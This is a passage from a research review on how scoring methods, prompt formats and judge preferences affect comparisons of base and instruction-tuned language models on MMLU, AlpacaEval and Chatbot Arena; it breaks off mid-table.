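Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before using such a score. If the median total is below one half, most of the probability is on other tokens for at least half the questions. A low total is a warning, but the score may still be informative. In another test, "True" and "False" had almost no probability as judgements of a model's answers to TriviaQA questions, yet comparing their probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, at 0.86 on the same scale.

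Prefilling does not guarantee a high total probability for valid answers either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probability that models would give a valid whole number when choosing one from a range. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this probability stayed below 0.01% even with a prefilled opening. Such failures can have trivial causes. Guo and colleagues found that omitting the space at the end of a prompt could make a space the most probable next token.

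### Option labels and solved examples

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) changed the labels on MMLU's answer options and adjusted the instruction to match. The average score across 20 instruction-tuned models was 42.2% with letters, 63.1% with the numbers 1 to 4 and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

Much of this difference probably comes from a strict marking rule. A written reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the requested symbol, so "2" was wrong when the key was "B", even if the "2" referred to the second option. The 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 0% with letters and 63.6% with numbers. Random guessing among the letters would have scored higher than 0%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain that result.

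On MMLU-Pro, an average of 51% of replies were valid labels when the options had letters, compared with 99% when they had numbers. Many models replied with numbers even when Lim and Lim asked for letters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that nearly always gave a valid label scored 79.9% on MMLU with letters and 79.6% with numbers. The averages mostly measure whether models follow the requested format, and they are rough because the experiment used compressed models and tested the largest ones on only 5% of the questions.

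The order of solved examples in a prompt can also change the score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only the order of the examples. The score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the original order produced the lowest score. Verma tried five of the 120 possible orders on one model, so the experiment does not show how large the effect usually is.

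An example in the prompt can also bias a model towards a particular letter. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B opinion questions with a sample layout that ended in "Answer: C", its first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter.

### Extraction rules and length limits

Generated-answer scoring avoids the first-token problem, but the extraction rule alone can change a score by more than 35 points. Verma saved one set of replies from Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

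The limit on reply length can matter even more. Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on the same problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but only 51.6% with a limit of 256, because the shorter limit cut off 59% of its replies.

Mathematics replies are long, and a letter is usually easier to extract than a number surrounded by calculations. Still, a tuned model that explains its answer first needs a higher length limit than a base model that writes only a letter. A limit that suits the base model could cut off the tuned model's reply before it reaches the answer, hiding knowledge that the tuned model has kept.

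### Gains that come from handling the format

After instruction tuning, a model may seem to know more only because it answers in the required form more often. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) tuned a model on a collection of language tasks with one example per task. Correctly formatted answers rose from 27% to 97%, and exact matches with the expected answer rose from 12.8% to 43%. With 200 examples per task, exact matches reached 52%, so a single example produced about three quarters of that gain, even though it can teach few facts about a task.

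Lim and Lim also compared base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the change in score from base to tuned, in percentage points, for the three largest pairs.

| Model | Letters, no examples | Numbers, no examples | Letters, three examples | Numbers, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | +13.9 | +1.0 | +27.0 | +0.7 |
| Llama 8B | +4.6 | +8.1 | +13.6 | −9.2 |
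| Mistral 7B | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.6 |

With lettered options and no examples, tuning appears to have taught the Qwen model a great deal, but with numbered options it appears to have taught it almost nothing. For the Llama model with numbered options, tuning appears to help when there are no examples and harm when there are three. Each row compares the same two models on the same questions, so at least part of these differences must come from the test format.

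Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated format from content more directly in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 questions from MMLU and five other tests into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, then trained GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others.

Training only on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2%. The open-ended score stayed at 26.6%, and the share of questions the model could answer in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. The model would have appeared to have learned more facts if it had been tested only on multiple-choice questions.

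When Liu and colleagues trained the model on all four formats, its open-ended score rose to 34.2%. The test questions were not in the training set, so the model likely improved because it could better access what it already knew, although the training may also have taught it some related facts. This fits the explanation that tuning can leave knowledge intact but change how the model uses it. Multiple-choice scores may not reflect most of that change, since the four-format training raised the multiple-choice score to 52.7%, slightly less than multiple-choice training did.

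Learning a format does not explain every gain from post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) tested whether it explained gains in writing how-to instructions, as scored by an AI judge. The paper applied the same post-training to checkpoints from different stages of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining. It also kept the base model fixed and limited the topics used in reinforcement learning. If the model had mainly learned a format, weaker checkpoints should have gained about as much as stronger ones, and the benefit should have spread easily to topics outside the training data. The paper concluded that learning the format could not account for the improvement. The task required whole procedures, so the result does not show that tuning adds the kind of facts MMLU tests.

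### Fair comparison of base and tuned models

A comparison between a base model and a tuned model can be unfair even when both get identical prompts. Even with solved examples in the prompt, the base model has seen only a few cases of the task, while the tuned model may have been trained on many similar ones. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) calls a direct comparison unfair for this reason and instead measures how closely the performance of base and tuned models correlates across tasks.

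The layout of the options also affects scores. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports an average MMLU score of 63.6% with labelled options but 40.1% with full-text options that the prompt does not list. Scores on some other tests were higher with full-text options.

Qian and colleagues found full-text options more useful than lettered ones for testing small base models. They tested 26 two-billion-parameter models on 80 tasks in four languages, looking for set-ups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Full-text options did better in 76% of their comparisons with other layouts, against 20% for lettered options. For three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Five solved examples worked better than none at both scales, and several prompts worked better than one.

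The choice of set-up can reverse a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two set-ups that differed in layout, in the measure of success and in how they corrected and averaged the scores. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 changed order, giving a rank correlation of −0.6. No independent standard establishes which set-up is best, and there is little evidence on larger models. Still, a small base model's low score on lettered questions may reflect trouble with the layout. If its tuned version has the same trouble, both versions could score near chance, and the model would appear unchanged.

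In mathematics, the evaluation method can easily favour one model over the other. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave each model 20 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On GSM8K, the tuned version of Llama3-70B trailed its base model by 32.7 points without examples, but the gap was only 3.9 points with eight examples.

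On MATH-500, another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with the usual marking program, but only 0.8 points higher with a different one. Munjal and colleagues also made each base model start its attempts with different tokens, but sampled the tuned models repeatedly in the ordinary way. Tuned models may nearly always open a reply with the same token, so the base models' attempts were probably more varied, which is an advantage when only one has to succeed.

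Two scoring methods can give different results even when the model's replies are valid. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, which was already instruction-tuned, to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. Choi tested it with ten wordings of the same instruction and measured the standard deviation of its accuracy across them.

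| Method | Before training | After training with one instruction | After training with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes its answer | 1.21 points | 1.41 points | 1.71 points |
| The program picks the more probable label | 1.36 points | 1.19 points | 1.38 points |

In Choi's experiment, training seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording when it wrote its answers, but not when the program compared the probabilities of the two labels. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and about 99.8% of written answers were valid labels. The differences are small and the task does not test factual knowledge, but the experiment shows that an apparent effect of training can depend on the scoring method even when format errors are rare.

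A scoring method that suits a model poorly can also hide a real change behind a flat score. Suppose a base model would score 65% under a suitable method but scores 57% because it handles lettered options badly. Instruction tuning then fixes the format problem but makes the model worse at recalling facts, which lowers its score by eight points, so the tuned model also scores 57%. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would show that some answers had changed, but not which changes came from format and which from knowledge.

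Such a case would be easier to detect if the evaluator tested both versions with lettered and full-text options, and with written replies where possible. The evaluator would also need to check that each version assigns most of its probability to the options, that nearly all written replies are complete and valid, and that the results hold across several prompts. If the two versions still score the same under methods that suit each of them, a scoring fault is a less likely explanation, and there is more support for the view that tuning changed the model's presentation or its use of knowledge. Real gains and losses could still cancel, however.

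## Experiments that tune one base model on different instruction data

Two studies from 2023 showed how widely judged helpfulness and knowledge scores can diverge. In each, researchers trained copies of the same base models on different instruction datasets and gave every copy the same tests. Copies of the same base model start with the same stored knowledge, so any difference in their scores comes from the training or from how well a test suits the tuned model.

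### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers built assistants by collecting ChatGPT's answers and training an open model to reproduce them. Some reported that their assistants nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 conversations that people had posted on the ShareGPT website with ChatGPT answers from a research collection and public chat channels.

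About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result. By this measure, about 70% of the imitation answers were equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure counts ties in full, so it is higher than a win rate would be. As a judge, GPT-4 showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

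The workers compared the tuned models with ChatGPT, so the 70% does not measure how much tuning improved on the base models. About that improvement, Gudibande and colleagues report only that the base models often failed to follow instructions, while the tuned ones stayed on task.

Training on ShareGPT-Mix did not improve scores on MMLU, Natural Questions or the programming test HumanEval, and it lowered some of them. Using a larger base model raised scores, but adding more imitation data did not.

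The team also built NQ-Synthetic, a small dataset aimed only at the Natural Questions test. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and prompted ChatGPT to write 6,000 similar ones, with answers of only a few words. The table shows how this dataset affected scores on the test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10% | 15% |
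| NQ-Synthetic | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so tuning on NQ-Synthetic closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the untuned 13B model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task is far easier than imitating it in general.

Part of the 12-point gap between the two tuned 13B models could come from the form of their answers, because a reply counts as correct only when it exactly matches an accepted answer. NQ-Synthetic trains a model to reply in a few words, while ShareGPT-Mix trains it to write paragraphs. The scores therefore do not show that the model learned new facts from NQ-Synthetic or lost facts after ShareGPT-Mix. Solved examples in the prompt might reduce the difference in form by showing how short the answer should be, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it used any, describing the test as three-shot in one place and zero-shot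 in another.

Style changed much more clearly. The table compares the models' answers with one ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The last column gives the result for a second ChatGPT answer, as a rough upper limit.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
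| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. For example, it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but the basic method has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues think raters who lack expert knowledge or have little time to check can easily miss such errors.

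The large change in style and the flat MMLU score are consistent with a change in presentation alone. They do not prove it, because the study neither compared answers of matched length and layout nor checked whether gains on some MMLU questions cancelled losses on others.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each of twelve instruction datasets. They ran MMLU with no solved examples (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). They measured judged helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The table shows results for the untuned model and six of the tuned ones.

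| Training data | Source of the answers | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, five-shot | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3% | 46.4% | – |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 43.3% | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| Flan V2 | Existing language-task datasets | 50.6% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 45.0% | 46.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 49.3% | 47.7% | 70.5% |
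| Self-instruct | The GPT-3 base model | 30.4% | 32.1% | 5.0% |

The untuned model has no win rate because the team considered it too poor at following instructions to be worth judging.

Of the twelve tuned models, the one trained on Flan V2 had the highest zero-shot MMLU score but the lowest win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to Davinci-003's. The ShareGPT model scored only 1.3 points lower on MMLU but had a win rate of 70.5%. Training on Open Assistant data raised the zero-shot MMLU score by only one point, but the resulting model's win rate was above 50%.

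Across all twelve datasets, the correlation between zero-shot MMLU score and win rate is about 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. It falls to about zero without Self-instruct, which did badly on both measures. With five-shot scores, the correlation across all twelve datasets is about −0.05. Twelve datasets are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. A moderate link is therefore possible, but there is little evidence of one.

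Two of the datasets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, contain the same 52,002 requests and differ only in the answers. Davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers and GPT-4 wrote GPT4-Alpaca's, which are about two and a half times as long on average. Training on GPT-4's answers instead of Davinci-003's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, but the five-shot MMLU score by only 0.2 points. With LLaMA 7B as the base model, the win rate rose from 21.4% to 57.3%, while the five-shot MMLU score fell from 40.0% to 37.4%. GPT-4 was also the judge here, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

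The content of the answers seems to have changed too. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. LLaMA 13B answered 39.9% of them truthfully after training on Alpaca and 69.0% after training on GPT4-Alpaca. Some of the gain came from vaguer answers or refusals, since the share of informative answers fell from 99.9% to 87.5%. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 39.8% to 56.7%. AI classifiers graded the answers, so style could have affected the scores. If the gain is real, it supports the explanation that knowledge stays intact but the model uses it differently when it writes replies.

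### The judges' preferences

Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate GPT-4 gave a 13B model and the average number of unique tokens in the model's replies. They then wrote a simple program that always picked the answer with more unique tokens. It usually gave higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but a linear fit to its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

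The team doubts that GPT-4 judged answers only by their token count. Fuller answers tend to contain both more distinct words and more useful material, so the correlation cannot show which of these GPT-4 rewarded. The correlation does help explain the low win rate of the model tuned on Flan V2, whose training responses average less than a tenth the length of ShareGPT's. A model that has learned to answer in a few words may lose to a longer answer even when it is correct.

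Eighteen researchers and students also judged some of the models. They read answers to 332 instructions without knowing which model had written each answer. They marked whether each answer was acceptable and which of two answers was more helpful. Pairs of annotators had an agreement score of 0.84 on acceptability and 0.72 on preference.

Human evaluators compared Tülu 65B, a LLaMA model trained on a mixture of seven human-written and AI-written datasets, with three other models. It did better than its 7B version and a 65B model trained only on the human-written part of the mixture, but worse than ChatGPT. These results largely agreed with GPT-4's win rates and with the benchmarks.

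GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed in one case. GPT-4 gave Tülu 7B a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), but the annotators found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. The 65B model also had a much higher zero-shot MMLU score, at 60.4% against 44.8%.

The annotators did not compare the Flan V2 model with the ShareGPT model, so the study's largest gap between win rate and MMLU score is based only on GPT-4's judgement.

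### Why ShareGPT data raised MMLU in only one study

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by seven points, but Gudibande and colleagues found no gain from a dataset made up mostly of such conversations. Much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. The seven-point gain was measured zero-shot, while Gudibande and colleagues included five solved examples in the prompt.

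Adding five examples to the prompt raised the untuned 13B model's score from 42.3% to 46.4% and lowered the ShareGPT model's from 49.3% to 47.7%. The gain from tuning shrank from 7.0 points to 1.3. If tuning had changed 30% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.46 points, so a gain of 1.3 would be small but probably not due to chance. Gudibande and colleagues plot their MMLU results without printing the values, and a 1.3-point difference would be hard to see on a graph.

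The same comparison at other sizes gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Base model | Change after ShareGPT, zero-shot | Change after ShareGPT, five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +13.0 | +5.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | +7.0 | +1.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | +2.6 | −0.5 |

For the 7B model, the choice of prompt accounts for only a little more than half of the gain. The remaining 5.7 points conflict with the flat result that Gudibande and colleagues report. Wang, Ivison and colleagues made two training passes over ShareGPT conversations alone, while Gudibande and colleagues made one pass over a mix of ShareGPT conversations and other ChatGPT answers. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

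Prompting had a similar effect with the other datasets. Tuning on eleven of the twelve raised LLaMA 13B's zero-shot score, but only five raised its five-shot score. On average, the zero-shot score rose 2.5 points and the five-shot score fell 1.9 points.

Solved examples in a prompt give a model no lasting knowledge, and instruction tuning seems to have helped in much the same way. Most of the 13B model's zero-shot gain from tuning on ShareGPT is therefore better evidence of a change in how the model handles the test than of newly learned facts.

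Larger models also gained less from the Tülu mixture. The zero-shot gain fell from 13.3 points for LLaMA 7B to 7.0 for 13B, 3.1 for 30B and 0.5 for 65B. With five examples, tuning lowered the 65B model's score by 2.5 points from 63.3%. That starting score was well below the maximum, so a ceiling cannot explain why the score did not rise. Yet the win rate was higher for the tuned 65B model, at 61.8%, than for the tuned 7B model, at 48.6%.

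Results from a recall test are harder to interpret. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tested LLaMA 13B on TyDiQA, a set of questions in eleven languages. Without any source text, the model scored 11.5 before tuning and 7.1 after tuning on ShareGPT. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the score also fell, from 43.2 to 30.5. Forgotten facts could explain the first drop but not easily the second. The second drop could come from longer replies, because the score depends on overlap with a short reference answer, or from weaker skills in languages other than English, which is the explanation the team suggests.

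### Exam-like training data

Training LLaMA 13B on Flan V2, which turns existing language-task datasets into instructions, raised its MMLU score by 8.3 points zero-shot and 4.8 points five-shot. Five solved examples in the prompt can provide most of the benefit of training on ShareGPT data but not all of the benefit of training on Flan V2, so training on similar tasks seems to teach the model something that the examples do not.

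Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied such practice in 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They call it training on the test task, which is different from training on the test's own questions. They first compared models from before and after November 2023, allowing for the amount of computation used in pretraining:

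score = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is the pretraining computation, and *c* is the value of log *C* at which scores begin to rise above chance. *α* is the rate of improvement after that point. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. On MMLU, that lead was about seven percentage points.

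The team then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, roughly 30 million tokens in total. After this training, the newer models' lead disappeared. *θ* fell to about −0.005, a difference of half a point in the older models' favour that was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance level to more than ten points above it.

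To check whether the newer models already knew more than the older ones before this training, the researchers changed the layout of the questions. When they scored MMLU with full-text options that the prompt did not list, the newer models had no significant lead. The researchers also made the reverse change to ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use full-text scoring. The newer models had no significant lead on the original versions, but with lettered options they led by about as much as on standard MMLU.

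Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the usual form of MMLU measures both knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions. The newer models had more of this skill. Developers had begun to put instruction data into pretraining, or to choose pretraining data by how much it raised benchmark scores. A base model trained this way has less multiple-choice skill left to gain from instruction tuning, so its MMLU score is more likely to stay flat.

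The extra training may have taught the models some facts, since 100,000 exam questions must contain some. But the full-text results make it unlikely that the newer models originally led because they knew more. A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), recommends giving models such training by default before comparing them on benchmarks.

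In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, a model trained on one example per task scored 43%, barely above the 42.6% from picking a permitted label at random. With at most 50 examples per task, training on deliberately wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. These tasks don't test knowledge, but the results show that a score can rise by 30 points with almost no improvement in choosing between the permitted answers.

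Evidence also suggests that a model can hold a fact without being able to use it in every format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to answer questions about facts in different formats during training. The model became competent at open questions after 85,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. Once the model could use a fact in some other format, it could use it to answer a multiple-choice question by the expected step in 72.3% of cases, and an open question in 49.7%. Exam practice could therefore raise an MMLU score by making stored facts easier to use in multiple-choice questions.

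### Data that lowers the score

Tuning LLaMA 13B on Self-instruct data lowered its MMLU score by 11.9 points zero-shot and 14.3 points five-shot. The GPT-3 base model generated this dataset, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues blame its poor quality for declines on most of their tests.

The size of the drop suggests that the model forgot a great deal, but other results suggest a problem with the test. After the same training, LLaMA 7B scored 35.6% on zero-shot MMLU, higher than the 13B model's 30.4%. Yet the 13B model did better in mathematics, general reasoning, programming and TyDiQA, including the version with no source text. The larger model is unlikely to have ended up knowing less than the smaller one only about the subjects in MMLU. A new tendency, such as favouring one answer letter, could have caused part of the drop, although the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

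Tuning on Open Assistant data raised the zero-shot score by 1.0 point but lowered the five-shot score by 9.7 points. An evaluator who used only one kind of prompt would report either almost no change or serious harm, depending on which they chose. The dataset consists of conversations, so it may have contained nothing like a prompt with five solved exam questions.

Even accurate training data can make a model worse at answering factual questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) trained five models from the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 families on sets of facts grouped by how well each model already knew them. Performance rose as the number of examples grew from 60 to 240, then generally declined. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model had already known the training facts. A flat score after instruction tuning could therefore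 result from an early gain cancelled by a later loss.

### Repetitions on newer base models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, ran a similar experiment on LLaMA 2. They took 20,000 examples from each of three datasets: Alpaca for general requests, CodeAlpaca for programming, and P3, which consists of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, like Flan. GPT-4 rated the tuned models' answers to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, and the table gives the average rating out of 100. The MMLU scores are zero-shot.

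| Training data | MMLU, 7B | GPT-4 rating, 7B | MMLU, 13B | GPT-4 rating, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | – | 52.1% | – |
| Alpaca | 42.2% | 60.6 | 47.9% | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 41.0% | 57.4 | 51.5% | 62.4 |
| P3 | 46.0% | 45.8 | 50.3% | 47.8 |

At 7B, tuning on P3 again produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest helpfulness rating. It raised the MMLU score by 5.2 points, about as much as adding solved examples to the prompt does without any tuning. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the untuned LLaMA 2 7B scored 46.1% with five examples.

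The P3 model fell behind in completeness, readability and factuality, but not in logical correctness. GPT-4 rated the logical correctness of the three 7B models almost equally, at 47.6 for Alpaca, 48.8 for CodeAlpaca and 47.2 for P3. In the same order, the completeness ratings were 48.0, 40.2 and 29.0, and the readability ratings were 88.0, 83.8 and 64.4. The P3 model also received the lowest factuality rating, 40.0 against 55.4 for Alpaca, despite its higher MMLU score. A short answer may leave out facts that the model could still pick from a list, which is one way intact knowledge can go unused in conversation.

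A model can do well on both measures. Training the 7B model on both Alpaca and P3 gave an MMLU score of 43.8% and a rating of 58.2, close to the rating for Alpaca alone.

P3's advantage on MMLU did not carry over to LLaMA 2 13B. All seven datasets and combinations lowered that model's score by 0.6 to 4.3 points. The 13B model started from a higher score, so it may already have had most of the exam skill that P3 gave the 7B model.

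Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, repeated the approach on a much larger scale, tuning more than 1,000 models. They report results mainly for ten base models of about seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo. They trained each base model on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, then tested it on MMLU, Natural Questions, AlpacaEval and nine other benchmarks.

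Alpaca and UltraChat, two general-purpose datasets, usually raised scores across the benchmarks. Three sets of Flan examples lowered most scores, with Natural Questions as the exception, whereas Flan V2 had produced a large MMLU gain in 2023. Harada and colleagues used a version of Flan whose prompts leave out the answer options, so their models were not trained to choose from a list. Their result fits the view that training with listed options drives much of the gain on MMLU. The studies also differ in their base models and in the amount of data, 1,000 examples against 100,000, so the missing options may not fully explain the different results.

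The effect of a dataset depended on the base model. Some models improved with almost any of the datasets, and others barely changed. Harada and colleagues also compared the probabilities that 757 tuned models assigned to text from the test questions. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data.

Datasets tended to help more when the base model already predicted their text well. Training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve accuracy. If instruction tuning raised scores mainly by adding facts, twenty times as much data should usually have helped.

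## Studies of what human and AI judges reward

When judges prefer a tuned model's answers but its factual score has not changed, the answers may serve readers better, or they may only be longer and more neatly laid out. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by correcting win rates for style and by editing answers so that only the style or only a fact changes.

### Length and AlpacaEval

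A one-sentence instruction about how much detail to give can change a model's AlpacaEval win rate by 41 points. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be concise while still giving all the necessary information. An AI judge compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be concise, although its stored knowledge was the same in both cases.

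The team corrected for length by fitting a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(*m* + *φ* × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + *r*)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number *x* into a probability. Here *m* measures how much the judge prefers the model's answers to the reference model's, apart from their length, and *r* adjusts for the difficulty of each request. The difference in length between the two answers is *d*, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. A larger *φ* means length affects the verdict more. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little over a fairly long one.

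To get the corrected win rate, the team sets *d* to zero for every request and averages the predictions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Suppose *m* and *r* are zero, *φ* is 0.6, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The ordinary win rate would be about 61%, and the corrected one would be 50%.

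The table gives the win rates of four models before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise answers, before → after | Standard answers, before → after | Detailed answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
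| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% → 4.5% | 2.6% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still did worse than its standard ones after the correction. The concise answers may have left out useful material, or the correction may not have removed the whole effect of length.

The rankings also changed. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the reference answers, rose 20 places. Guanaco 13B, an open model, fell 12 places, and several preference-tuned open models fell eight. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models may have exploited the judge's preference for length.

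The length correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, so the closer match suggests only that the AI judge had favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did.

### Style in public votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran at the time. It added four features to the formula behind the Arena's ratings: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each feature enters as a proportional difference, (A − B) ÷ (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values for that feature. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between 500 and 520.

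Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. The same increase in lists would win it only about 51%. Lists seemed more important when LMSYS left length out of the formula, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

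The table shows how the rankings changed. Markdown is the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warns that these results are observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the formula would count some of that improvement as an effect of length.

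Users of Scale AI's chat application also favoured long answers. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more careful work.

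Tone also affects which answers win. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Correcting for style, tone and emoji lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

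The right correction can depend on the task and the setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site went back to ratings without a style correction for web search answers in August 2025, because style had a different effect there. In May 2026, it began correcting some votes for a bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies in a conversation.

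### Factual errors and AI judges

An AI judge may penalise a change of tone far more heavily than a false statement. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) edited a tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers to the 500 requests in Arena-Hard and had an AI judge compare them with GPT-4's. For one version, they changed an important fact in each answer, for example by saying that a condition never held when the original said it always did. For the other versions, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers and was told to keep the factual claims.

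| Edit | Loss of original score |
|---|---|
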